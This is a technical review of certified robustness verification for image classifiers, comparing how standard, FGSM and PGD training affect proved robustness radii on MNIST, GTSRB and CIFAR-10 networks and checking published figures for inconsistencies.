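A certified accuracy at 2/255 does not show how many inputs could still be certified at 3/255. Which network looks more robust can also depend on the radius. Bosman and colleagues compared two standard-trained MNIST networks, each on training images it classified correctly. At a radius of 0.012, the first was robust on 100% of its images and the second on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

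An alternative is to find each image's critical radius, the largest radius at which the network is robust on it. A binary search can find this radius because robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller one, since the smaller region lies inside the larger. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes a common version, which raises an upper limit until the verifier fails and then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval.

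Bosman and colleagues search a fixed grid instead. For MNIST it has 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB it has 102 radii in steps of 1/255. If every query got an answer, a search over 200 radii would need at most eight queries. Time-outs complicate matters, as in this invented search over radii from 1/255 to 15/255:

1. At 8/255, the verifier finds a counterexample. The critical radius must be smaller.
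2. At 4/255, it finds a proof. The critical radius is at least 4/255.
3. At 6/255, it runs out of time, which narrows nothing.
4. At 5/255, it runs out of time again.
5. At 7/255, it finds a counterexample.

The critical radius is therefore at least 4/255 and less than 7/255. Bosman and colleagues record the largest proved radius, here 4/255, as a conservative estimate. The smallest radius with a counterexample, 7/255, is the upper bound. They call the difference, 3/255, the verification gap, and they call an unanswered query inside it a critical termination.

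When the verifier answers every relevant query, the gap is a single grid step. On the 12 standard-trained MNIST networks, critical terminations occurred in only 61 of 2,301 searches. The gaps are wider for networks that are harder to verify. On one fully connected GTSRB architecture, the average gap was 0.010 after standard training and 0.029, or more than seven grid steps, after PGD training. With gaps that large, comparing only the proved radii may understate the benefit of PGD training.

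### Reading the share at any radius

Once every image has its two bounds, the share at any radius on the grid follows by counting. The verified share at ε is the fraction of images whose proved radius is at least ε. The fraction without a counterexample at ε or below is an upper bound on the robust share. Take five correctly classified images with these invented results, in units of 1/255:

| Image | Largest proved radius | Smallest radius with a counterexample |
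| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |

At 2/255, the verifier has proved four of the five images robust and found a counterexample for the other, so the robust share is exactly 80%. At 4/255, it has proofs for images 4 and 5 and counterexamples for images 1 and 2, but image 3 is unresolved, so the robust share is either 40% or 60%. If no query succeeds on an image, that image has no bounds, and leaving it out of the distribution changes the denominator.

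Kielhöfer and colleagues also use the distribution to find the largest radius at which a chosen share of images, for example 95%, is still robust. They call this radius the robustness margin, which is different from the margin between class scores.

All this information takes many more queries than a test at one radius. To save time, Bosman and colleagues run k queries on the same image in parallel, dividing the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts. If one query is at radius a and another at a larger radius b, a proof at b makes the query at a unnecessary, and a counterexample at a makes the one at b unnecessary. The program can then stop the redundant query and choose a new radius. On the 12 MNIST networks, the averages per image were:

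| Parallel queries (k) | Queries | Elapsed time (s) | Total processor time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.68 | 9,781 | 10,162 |
| 2 | 11.78 | 6,717 | 12,750 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 5,574 | 19,582 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 4,433 | 27,234 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 5,878 | 15,657 |

Running two queries in parallel cut the elapsed time by almost a third but used about a quarter more processor time. Beyond eight queries, the search became slower again because each query had less memory. Every value of k led to the same estimates of the critical radius. Bosman and colleagues could not reliably stop a running query on graphics cards, so they used an ordinary binary search for their CIFAR-10 and GTSRB experiments.

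### A check on published figures

A proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, so the robust share of a fixed set of images cannot rise as the radius grows. A verifier might occasionally time out at a small radius and succeed at a larger one, but the proof at the larger radius also covers the smaller one. If a published share rises with the radius by more than sampling error can explain, the measurement is wrong.

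The MNIST figures from Deshmukh and colleagues fail this check. The table gives the percentage of images verified for two of their networks, one trained with PGD and the other trained to minimise a loss based on interval bounds.

| Radius | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 30 | 43 | 63 | 65 | 60 |
| Interval-bound training | 18 | 47 | 77 | 78 | 75 |

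The study used 512 random test images for each radius, so the samples may differ from column to column. But sampling error on the difference between two columns is only about 5 or 6 points, while the shares rise by 35 points for one network and 60 for the other. If the proofs at 0.08 are valid, the interval-trained network must also be robust at 0.01 on about 78% of images, not 18%. Either the small-radius runs missed most of the available proofs or some of the large-radius proofs are wrong, and the percentages alone don't show which. The CIFAR-10 shares in the same study fall or stay level near zero as the radius grows, as they should. They are better evidence on training methods, although passing this check doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

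### Proofs, software and rounding

Certified accuracy is a lower bound only if the verifier works as intended. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this by training 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks do not find. Any proof of robustness on one of those inputs had to be false. The test exposed bugs in several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. They also report that one team in the 2023 competition claimed proofs for every query in a set of image classifiers, and the organisers later found the result unsound.

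Even a bug-free verifier may prove something about a slightly different network from the one in use, because most proofs ignore the rounding in a deployed network's floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in a 32-bit implementation.

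Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a proof that is correct for a network computed in exact real numbers may not hold for the deployed network. Precision and the order of operations vary with the hardware and software, and on parallel hardware the order can change between runs. Every verifier they tested failed on at least some networks built to exploit these differences. Running the verifier at higher precision does not solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds its calculations. Szász and colleagues expect a practical solution to need strong assumptions about where and how the network runs.

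The risk appears much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for errors in the certificates of three such image classifiers, using perturbations limited by their total Euclidean size instead of the change to each pixel. At the usual radii, the search found no false certificates among the test images, because the rounding errors were tiny and most images passed the robustness check by a comfortable margin. It did find false certificates when an adversary had chosen the weights. In comparisons of untampered networks, time-outs and small samples are therefore likely to distort the verified share far more than rounding.

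## What happened when the same networks were trained all three ways?

Bosman and colleagues trained several architectures all three ways and measured how far a verifier could prove each version robust. Their best evidence comes from four fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. Two classify MNIST digits and two classify GTSRB road signs. The verifier left much more undecided for their CIFAR-10 networks and their convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image.

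### The networks and the procedure

The two MNIST networks were chosen from 12 published networks, all trained in the standard way, because they had the lowest and highest median critical radius. The network with the lowest was nn, which has 512 ReLUs and 269,000 weights. The network with the highest was relu_4_1024, which has about 3,000 ReLUs and 2.9 million weights. The two road-sign networks were GTSRB_6_256, with about 1,000 ReLUs, and GTSRB_7_1024, with about 6,000.

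Bosman and colleagues used the published MNIST networks as the standard versions and trained the FGSM and PGD versions themselves. FGSM training used a random start. On MNIST, it used a radius of 0.2 and ran for 20 epochs, while PGD training used a radius of 0.3 and ran for 100 epochs. On GTSRB, both methods used a radius of 8/255. They chose the learning rates with an automatic search.

They then took the first 100 MNIST test images and a random sample of 100 GTSRB test images, balanced across the classes. For every image that a network classified correctly, they searched for the critical radius, with the one-hour limit per query. The MNIST searches used a branch-and-bound verifier, and the GTSRB searches used α,β-CROWN on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory.

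### The proved radius rose on all four networks

In the table, "searched" is the number of test images, out of 100, that the network classified correctly and the verifier examined. The gap is the average distance between the largest proved radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample. The last column gives the share of searched images with at least one unanswered query between those two radii. The verifier answered at least one query for every one of these images.

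| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Searched | Mean proved radius | Average gap | Unanswered query in gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST nn | Standard | 75.7% | 81 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 5% |
| | FGSM | 91.0% | 89 | 0.174 | 0.003 | 31% |
| | PGD | 80.2% | 77 | 0.268 | 0.003 | 35% |
| MNIST relu_4_1024 | Standard | 94.1% | 93 | 0.073 | 0.003 | 19% |
| | FGSM | 97.8% | 100 | 0.223 | 0.003 | 36% |
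| | PGD | 78.2% | 77 | 0.290 | 0.003 | 31% |
| GTSRB_6_256 | Standard | 80.0% | 84 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 25% |
| | FGSM | 60.4% | 71 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 66% |
| | PGD | 61.3% | 69 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 67% |
| GTSRB_7_1024 | Standard | 79.4% | 89 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 63% |
| | FGSM | 58.6% | 66 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 76% |
| | PGD | 67.3% | 78 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 85% |

Adversarial training at least doubled the mean proved radius on every network, and PGD training multiplied it by almost nine on MNIST nn. PGD training always gave the largest mean, although its lead over FGSM on GTSRB_7_1024 was only 0.001, a quarter of a step on the search grid. Bosman and colleagues had expected adversarial training to help the least robust images and were surprised that the whole distribution moved upwards. The results on 100 training images were similar, with mean radii of 0.073, 0.244 and 0.290 for relu_4_1024, so the improvement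 was not limited to images the networks had already seen.

The test figures for the standard MNIST networks need a small correction, because the appendix comparing training methods probably lists training results in the test column. For relu_4_1024, its image count, lowest radius and mean radius are exactly the same for test images as for training images. Another appendix gives different test results for the same published network, with 97 correct images and a mean radius of 0.068. For nn, that appendix gives 76 images and a mean of 0.027, and 76 fits the network's 75.7% test accuracy better than the first appendix's 81. The mean radii in the two appendices differ by at most 0.005, far too little to affect the comparison with adversarial training.

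### Did the networks become more robust, or only easier to prove robust?

A proved radius could be larger because the network is more robust, or because the verifier succeeds more often on an equally robust network. The gap helps distinguish these explanations, because the mean proved radius plus the mean gap is an upper bound on the mean critical radius.

The true mean for relu_4_1024 lies between 0.073 and 0.076 with standard training, between 0.223 and 0.226 with FGSM training, and between 0.290 and 0.293 with PGD training. These ranges are far apart, so the difference comes from the networks and not from the verifier's success rate. The same holds for nn. On GTSRB_6_256, the standard network's mean is at most 0.013, while the means of the two adversarially trained versions are at least 0.023 and 0.027.

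The result for GTSRB_7_1024 is less clear. Its mean critical radius is between 0.007 and 0.017 with standard training, between 0.014 and 0.042 with FGSM training, and between 0.015 and 0.044 with PGD training. The standard range slightly overlaps the other two, so the averages alone do not prove that adversarial training made this network more robust, though the improvement could be very large.

The table's average gap of 0.005 for PGD training on GTSRB_6_256 cannot be right. The search on GTSRB moved in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a gap with an unanswered query inside it is at least two steps wide. If 67% of images had such a query, the average gap would have to be at least 0.0065. The standard version is also listed at 0.005, so the PGD figure may be a copying error. The mean proved radius of 0.027 does not depend on the gap.

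Each mean also covers a different set of images, because misclassified images are left out. Losing difficult images this way raises the mean too little to explain the difference from standard training. If the standard relu_4_1024 network dropped its 16 least robust images, to match the 77 counted for the PGD version, and all 16 had a proved radius of zero, its mean would rise only from 0.073 to 0.088.

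The results under attack show the same pattern. With standard training, the nn and relu_4_1024 networks had accuracies of 0.0% and 0.1% under a PGD attack at a radius of 0.2. FGSM training raised these figures to 44.4% and 64.7%, and PGD training raised them to 62.3% and 68.0%. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of inputs classified correctly and robustly, so the standard networks have almost no robustness at that radius.

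### How accuracy can reverse the order

The mean proved radius ignores misclassified images, while certified accuracy counts them as failures, and this changes the ranking at small radii.

At a radius of 0.003, less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, the verifier had proofs for every correctly classified test image on all three versions of relu_4_1024. The verified share of correct inputs was therefore 100% for each version. The certified accuracies were quite different:

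| Training of relu_4_1024 | Proved at 0.003, out of 100 test images | Smallest proved radius of any correct image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 93 or 97, depending on the table | 0.005 or 0.003 |
| FGSM | 100 | 0.017 |
| PGD | 77 | 0.007 |

PGD training gives the largest mean proved radius but the lowest certified accuracy, because the network misclassified 23 of the 100 images before any perturbation. FGSM training gives the highest certified accuracy, which remains 100% on these images up to a radius of 0.017. The result was similar for nn, where at a radius of 0.007 the verifier proved robustness for 89 of 100 images after FGSM training and 77 after PGD training.

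A single number can combine accuracy and proved radius. An image with a proved radius r counts towards certified accuracy at every radius up to r and at none beyond it. Adding this up over all the images gives the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius:

area = share of images classified correctly × mean proved radius of those images

This is also the mean proved radius when misclassified images count as zero. From the published image counts and means, the areas are:

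| Network | Standard | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST nn | 0.025 | 0.155 | 0.206 |
| MNIST relu_4_1024 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| GTSRB_6_256 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| GTSRB_7_1024 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

On relu_4_1024, the advantage of PGD over FGSM disappears. The area under the two curves is the same, but the PGD curve starts 23 points lower, so it must be higher at some larger radii. Even after this penalty for lost accuracy, both forms of adversarial training have a clear advantage over standard training on all four networks.

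The order is probably different on road signs at very small radii, where the standard network should come first. The standard version of GTSRB_6_256 classified 84 of the 100 images correctly, compared with 71 and 69 for the adversarially trained versions. The standard version cannot stay ahead at much larger radii, because its mean proved radius is only about 2/255.

### The rise in time-outs

The next table shows how much harder the adversarially trained networks were to verify. It gives the number of queries that reached the one-hour limit, for training and test images combined, with the average per searched image in brackets.

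| Network | Standard | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST nn | 3 (0.02) | 209 (1.2) | 178 (1.1) |
| MNIST relu_4_1024 | 40 (0.2) | 548 (2.8) | 227 (1.4) |
| GTSRB_6_256 | 70 (0.4) | 620 (4.2) | 598 (4.3) |
| GTSRB_7_1024 | 291 (1.5) | 900 (6.5) | 1,169 (7.0) |

On nn, time-outs became about 70 times as frequent after FGSM training and 59 times as frequent after PGD training. Total computing time rose from 171 hours with standard training to 972 with FGSM and 758 with PGD. But on relu_4_1024, it fell slightly, from 932 hours with standard training to 925 with PGD, partly because there were fewer correctly classified images to search.

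Proved radii grew despite more time-outs because, as Bosman and colleagues found, the difficult queries cluster around the boundary between safe radii and radii with a counterexample. On the fully connected MNIST networks, a time-out there usually reduced the proved radius by no more than one or two steps of 0.002, which is tiny compared with the mean proved radius of 0.2 or 0.3. On GTSRB_7_1024, however, the average gap between the proved radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample was about twice the mean proved radius after adversarial training. These results don't explain why adversarial training makes queries harder, since the networks also differ in how many of their ReLUs are unstable.

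### Convolutional networks on MNIST

For convolutional networks on MNIST, Bosman and colleagues used two published architectures, convSmall (about 5,000 ReLUs) and convMedG (about 8,000). Neither had a version trained with FGSM, so these results compare standard training only with other methods. Both had versions trained with PGDK, a form of PGD training, and the convMedG versions used training radii of 0.1 and 0.3.

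The third version of convSmall used DiffAI, which encloses everything the network could output over the permitted region in an approximate shape and includes that shape in the loss, rather than training on the result of an attack. DiffAI is therefore certified training in the sense used here, although Bosman and colleagues list it among the adversarial methods. Its results are not evidence about FGSM or PGD.

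| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Mean proved radius | Average gap | Time-outs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| convSmall | Standard | 98.3% | 0.138 | 0.012 | 484 |
| | DiffAI | 97.7% | 0.149 | 0.006 | 156 |
| | PGDK | 99.0% | 0.159 | 0.037 | 1,884 |
| convMedG | Standard | 98.6% | 0.127 | 0.016 | 656 |
| | PGDK, radius 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133 | 0.053 | 2,004 |
| | PGDK, radius 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288 | 0.036 | 1,537 |

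PGDK training at 0.3 more than doubled the mean proved radius of convMedG without reducing its accuracy. Training at 0.1 hardly changed the mean proved radius, but the resulting network appears more robust than the standard one. Its accuracy under a PGD attack at radius 0.2 was 40.6%, compared with 10.8% for the standard network, and its mean critical radius could be as high as 0.186, compared with at most 0.143. Training at 0.1 may well have produced robustness that the verifier could not prove within an hour.

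DiffAI had almost the opposite effect on convSmall. Under the same attack at radius 0.2, the DiffAI network scored 14.8% and the standard network scored 21.3%, so the DiffAI network looks less robust at that radius. But its mean proved radius was slightly higher than the standard network's, its gap was half as wide, and it caused a third as many time-outs.

The published account of these networks is inconsistent in places. The main table gives test accuracies of 99.7% for DiffAI and 99.8% for PGDK at 0.3, but two appendix tables give figures close to those above, which also fit the range stated in the text. The main table reports no images without an answer, but an appendix lists 6 for the standard convSmall network and 16 for convMedG with PGDK at 0.1. The text first reports that only PGDK at 0.3 brought a significant improvement, then that every mean except DiffAI's differed significantly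 from standard training. The large gain at 0.3 holds whichever statement is correct, but the smaller differences are much less certain.

### Why the CIFAR-10 results are set aside

On CIFAR-10, the verifier often failed to resolve any query for an image at any radius, and the mean excludes those images.

| Network | Training | Correct images with no answer | Images left | Mean proved radius of those left |
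| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR_7_1024 (fully connected) | Standard | 30% | 40 | 0.002 |
| | FGSM | 51% | 17 | 0.036 |
| | PGD | 62% | 18 | 0.006 |
| conv_big | Standard | 22% | 49 | 0.000 |
| | FGSM | 54% | 25 | 0.010 |
| | PGD | 47% | 19 | 0.010 |
| resnet_4b | Standard | 19% | 59 | 0.000 |
| | FGSM | 60% | 17 | 0.017 |

After adversarial training, roughly half or more of the correctly classified images had no verification result. Bosman and colleagues excluded all the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis for this reason, and because the fully connected one had low accuracy, between 37% and 54%. They decided against adding images on which the verifier was likely to succeed, because that would have favoured images that are easy to verify.

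The fully connected network shows why the remaining averages are unreliable. Its mean proved radius was six times as large with FGSM training as with PGD training, yet the PGD version was more accurate under a PGD attack at 4/255, at 37.6% against 30.8%. The means come from 17 and 18 images, and their difference may largely reflect which images the verifier finished.

A longer time limit would probably not have improved these results much. On the PGD version of CIFAR_7_1024, the verifier recorded 219 time-outs and 7,829 errors, which include running out of memory.

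The appendices appear to contain two mistakes about these networks. One table seems to swap the numbers of unanswered training and test images for CIFAR_7_1024, since they give the percentages in the main text only when switched back. The main table gives resnet_4b accuracies of 88.4% and 66.8%, but the table of attack results lists those figures for a larger network, resnet_18. For resnet_4b, the attack table lists 74.5% and 43.9%, which agree much better with the number of images searched.

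### Why the convolutional road-sign networks yield no usable radii

The two convolutional GTSRB architectures are much larger, with more than 200,000 ReLUs each. The verifier found counterexamples for them, but the radii it proved were generally zero, and the appendix gives no mean proved radius for any version. The share of inputs verified at any nonzero radius on the grid was therefore close to zero for every training method.

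The networks looked more robust after adversarial training, although there was no proof that they were. For the GTSRB_cnn_deep_game architecture, accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 rose from 12.9% after standard training to 32.9% after FGSM training and 45.8% after PGD training. The average gap also rose, from 0.016 to 0.029 and 0.048. Because the proved radii were about zero, the gap is roughly the average radius at which the verifier first found a counterexample, so counterexamples became harder to find.

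The failures on this architecture were again errors rather than time-outs, with 564, 1,258 and 2,108 for the three versions. The average query ended within half a minute. A result of zero on these networks therefore reflects the verifier and its hardware at least as much as the training method.

### How fair was the comparison?

On MNIST, FGSM training used a radius of 0.2 and PGD training used 0.3. The mean proved radii were close to these values, at 0.174 for nn and 0.223 for relu_4_1024 with FGSM, and 0.268 and 0.290 with PGD. The ratio of mean proved radius to training radius was 0.87 with FGSM and 0.89 with PGD for nn, and 1.12 and 0.97 for relu_4_1024, so neither method was consistently ahead by this measure. On GTSRB, both methods used 8/255, and their mean proved radii differed by at most 0.004, about one grid step. The larger training radius may thus explain most of PGD's advantage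 on MNIST. Training with both methods at both radii would settle the question, but Bosman and colleagues did not do this.

The clean accuracy of the PGD-trained MNIST networks is also unusually low. Classifying digits is easy, and 78.2% and 80.2% are poor results even for adversarial training at 0.3. The convMedG version trained at that radius had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, and still classified 93.0% of images correctly under a PGD attack at 0.3. The fully connected networks were just as inaccurate on the training images, at 78.0% and 79.9%, so they had failed to learn the task well rather than memorised the training set. The cause might be the fully connected design, the large radius or the choice of learning rates. PGD training lost its place at a radius of 0.003 because of 23 images, which are weak evidence against PGD training in general.

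The standard version of nn has a similar problem. FGSM training appears to raise its accuracy from 75.7% to 91.0%, whereas adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. The standard weights came from an earlier project, while Bosman and colleagues tuned the adversarial versions themselves, so better tuning may explain part of the difference. The standard version of relu_4_1024 was fairly accurate, and FGSM training still tripled the mean proved radius. On GTSRB, all the versions came from the same team.

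The published results cover only one network per architecture and training method, so they do not show how much the proved radius varies between training runs. The difference of 0.004 between FGSM and PGD on GTSRB_6_256 could easily be within that variation. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gains over standard training, which are large and appear on all four networks.

### A three-way comparison without FGSM

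Deshmukh and colleagues also trained one architecture in three ways, but with interval-bound training, a form of certified training, in place of FGSM. Their small recursive network has about 191,000 weights and applies the same layers repeatedly to refine an internal state. Within each dataset, all three versions used the same optimiser and number of epochs, so the standard network is a fairer baseline than the published MNIST networks in the other study.

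On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.004 (about 1/255), they verified 13% of the sampled images after standard training and 80% after PGD training at 8/255. Sampling error cannot explain a difference of 67 points. The denominator of these percentages is unclear, so they cannot be compared directly with certified accuracies. Still, the result is evidence that PGD training can greatly increase the verified share on CIFAR-10, evidence that Bosman and colleagues could not obtain with larger networks.

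Their MNIST baseline is harder to interpret. After standard training, they verified only 3% of images at a radius of 0.01, whereas Bosman and colleagues verified at least 93% of correctly classified training images at 0.012 on two standard networks. The recursive architecture may be unusually fragile or hard to verify. The MNIST shares for their other two networks also rise with the radius, which is impossible for a fixed set of images, so the CIFAR-10 comparison is safer to use.

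## How does the comparison change with the perturbation radius?

Deshmukh and colleagues found an advantage for PGD training on CIFAR-10 of 67 points at a radius of 0.004, but only 12 points at 0.001. The two measurements used the same networks and differed only in the certification radius, the size of the perturbations that the verifier had to rule out.

### Why one curve falls faster than the other

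The verified share at a given radius is the fraction of images proved robust to at least that radius, so it falls fastest around radii that are the largest proved for many images.

A rough formula shows where that happens. Close to an input, the margin is approximately a linear function of the pixels. Let m be the margin on the original image and S the sum of the absolute slopes, one for each pixel. A perturbation of radius ε can then lower the margin by at most εS, so

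critical radius ≈ m / S

Standard training increases m, but nothing in its loss penalises a large S. In adversarial training, the loss depends on the margin after the attack, which is about m − εS. At a training radius of 8/255, an S of 100 costs the network about 3 units of margin, and an S of 1,000 costs it about 31. Adversarial training therefore pushes S down, even if m also falls. These invented figures for four images use an S of 1,000 for the standard network and 100 for the PGD-trained one:

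| Image | Standard margin | Standard critical radius | PGD margin | PGD critical radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.0025 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.020 |

At a perturbation radius of 0.001, both networks are robust on all four images, and at 0.002 each is robust on three. At 0.005, the standard network is robust on one image and the PGD-trained network on three. At 0.008, the standard network is robust on none and the PGD-trained network on two. The standard network has the larger margin on every image, but its critical radii are all below 0.007.

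The share of inputs on which the PGD-trained network can be certified should also fall somewhere around its training radius. Once the network classifies an image with a comfortable margin at that radius, the loss on that image is small, so further training does little to extend the margin. This fits the results of Bosman and colleagues, whose fully connected MNIST networks had mean proved radii close to their training radii.

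The formula describes robustness, but robustness also becomes harder to prove as more units become unstable. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) conjectures that this difficulty grows exponentially at large radii. The verified share can therefore fall faster than the robust share as the radius grows.

### The curves on CIFAR-10

Deshmukh and colleagues tested their small recursive CIFAR-10 networks at five radii, with 512 images per radius and 60 seconds per image. The table gives the percentage verified.

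| Training | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 82 | 55 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Interval-bound, at 2/255 | 78 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| PGD, at 8/255 | 94 | 90 | 80 | 67 | 58 |
| PGD minus standard | 12 | 35 | 67 | 66 | 58 |

As the radius grew from 0.002 to 0.004, the share of inputs certified robust fell by 42 percentage points for the standard network and 10 for the PGD-trained network. The median proved radius was a little over 0.002 for the standard network and more than 0.008 for the PGD-trained one. The largest radius tested, 0.008, is about a quarter of the PGD training radius, so the test probably ended before the range where the PGD-trained network's share falls fastest.

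The benefit depends heavily on the radius. PGD training multiplied the verified share by 1.15 at a radius of 0.001 and by about 6 at 0.004. The difference in percentage points peaked in the middle of the range, and it must shrink to zero at radii so large that no inputs can be verified for either network.

The smallest radii also matter little in practice for ordinary image files, whose brightness levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. A radius of 0.001 or 0.002 is too small to reach any other image that such a file could store, so a proof covers only finer changes, such as those from processing after the file is opened. At 0.004, the first radius in the table that lets a pixel change by a full level, the standard network's share had already fallen to 13%.

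These percentages are probably shares of correctly classified images, and Deshmukh and colleagues do not give the clean accuracies. The PGD-trained network therefore has the higher certified accuracy only if it kept enough of the standard network's clean accuracy:

| Radius | Clean accuracy PGD must keep, relative to standard |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 87% |
| 0.002 | 61% |
| 0.004 | 16% |

In tests by Mao and colleagues, PGD training at 8/255 lowered a seven-layer convolutional network's clean accuracy from 91.27% to 78.71%, which is 86% of the original. If PGD training caused a similar proportional loss here, the two networks would be about level at a radius of 0.001, and the PGD-trained network would be well ahead from 0.002 upwards.

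A counting error would be more serious. If the program counted a proof whenever a network's prediction stayed the same, even if the prediction was wrong, a network that gave every image the same label would score 100%. The published definition of a proof rules this out, but the 94% figure raises doubts about whether the program followed that definition.

Deshmukh and colleagues give no attack accuracy for these networks either, so the standard network's 0% at 0.008 does not show that it was fragile on every image. Their verifier bounds each class's score separately and compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of the others. This is looser than bounding the difference directly, because the worst cases for two scores may occur at different perturbations.

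The interval-trained network did no better than the standard one. Mao and colleagues certified over 60% of all test images at 2/255 with tuned methods of the same family, so the poor result probably comes from this particular training set-up.

The ludwigw account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts the trained networks. Its page, *TRM CIFAR-10 PGD*, gives the same five percentages as the paper but describes a different network. The page lists seven attack steps, 50 epochs and 105.8 million weights, whereas the paper lists 20 steps (typically), 100 epochs and about 191,000 weights. The larger size exactly matches that of an aerospace logistics network in the same paper, so it may be a copying error. It is unclear which training recipe produced the percentages.

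### Why the MNIST curves are unusable

The MNIST shares rise with the radius, from 18% to 78% for the interval-trained network, which is impossible. The training radii also look wrong. Deshmukh and colleagues give 1/255 for interval-bound training and 2/255 for PGD. At a certification radius of 0.08, the interval-trained network would then be verified on 78% of images at about twenty times its training radius, and the PGD-trained network on 65% at about ten times. That is implausible if robustness tends to fade near the training radius.

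The paper's row may combine results from several networks, which could explain part of the rise. *TRM MNIST IBP (ε=0.15)*, by ludwigw, lists the same figures as the paper at 0.08 (78%) and 0.1 (75%), but for a released network trained at 0.15, a far more believable training radius for those results. At 0.06, however, the released network has 61% and the paper has 77%.

It would not explain the whole rise, because the shares also increase within single networks. The next table adds ludwigw's figures from *TRM MNIST IBP (ε=0.01)*, *TRM MNIST PGD (ε=0.15)* and *TRM MNIST PGD (ε=0.20)*.

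| Released network | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval-bound, trained at 0.01 | 68% | 61% | 75% | – |
| Interval-bound, trained at 0.15 | – | 61% | 78% | 75% |
| PGD, trained at 0.15 | – | 48% | 63% | 63% |
| PGD, trained at 0.20 | – | 45% | 60% | 58% |

All four networks gain between 14 and 17 points when the radius increases from 0.06 to 0.08, well beyond sampling error. Similar gains in four differently trained networks suggest that the runs at the two radii used different images or settings.

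In the two PGD rows, the network trained at a radius of 0.20 scored 3 to 5 points lower than the one trained at 0.15, and ludwigw concludes that a larger radius does not help. But those differences are within sampling error, even setting aside the measurement problem. The standard network is far behind in every version of the MNIST results, but none of the percentages is reliable enough to show how the share changes with the radius.

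### Where a small radius is not enough

On larger networks, a verifier may fail even at a small radius. Mao and colleagues trained their seven-layer network with PGD on three datasets, including TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Certified accuracy was near zero on every dataset and at every radius they tested, including CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the result is based on the first ten test images.

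| Dataset | Certification radius | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |

At a radius of 0.1, which is small for MNIST, the network classified 98.97% of images correctly under attack. Even a test of ten images is enough to rule out a certified accuracy close to that figure.

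In sharp contrast, Deshmukh and colleagues verified 58% of images at a radius of 0.008, which is almost the same as 2/255. The time limit cannot explain the difference, since Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image and Deshmukh and colleagues allowed 60. The architectures differ, and the denominators probably do too. The training radius may also be a reason, because Deshmukh and colleagues trained at 8/255, four times the certification radius, while Mao and colleagues trained much closer to 2/255 for their test at that radius. A result at 2/255 for Mao and colleagues' network trained at 8/255 would have helped to separate these explanations, but they do not list one.

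### Training at a larger radius than the one certified

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) contains the clearest experiment on the training radius. In a binarized network, hidden units output only 0 or 1, and weights are −1 or 1, or 0 for connections that training has removed. Verifying such a network is a logic problem that a specialised solver can settle exactly and very quickly.

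Jia and Rinard trained a small and a large convolutional architecture with a version of PGD training, at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They then verified every network at several radii. The table shows the results at the smaller radius for each dataset, where no query timed out, so the certified accuracy is also the true robust accuracy.

| Network and certification radius | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
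| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST small, 0.1 | 0.1 | 97.44% | 93.47% | 89.29% |
| | 0.3 | 94.31% | 91.74% | 90.24% |
| MNIST large, 0.1 | 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% |
| | 0.3 | 96.36% | 94.82% | 93.71% |
| CIFAR-10 small, 2/255 | 2/255 | 46.58% | 33.70% | 26.13% |
| | 8/255 | 37.75% | 33.88% | 32.18% |
| CIFAR-10 large, 2/255 | 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% |
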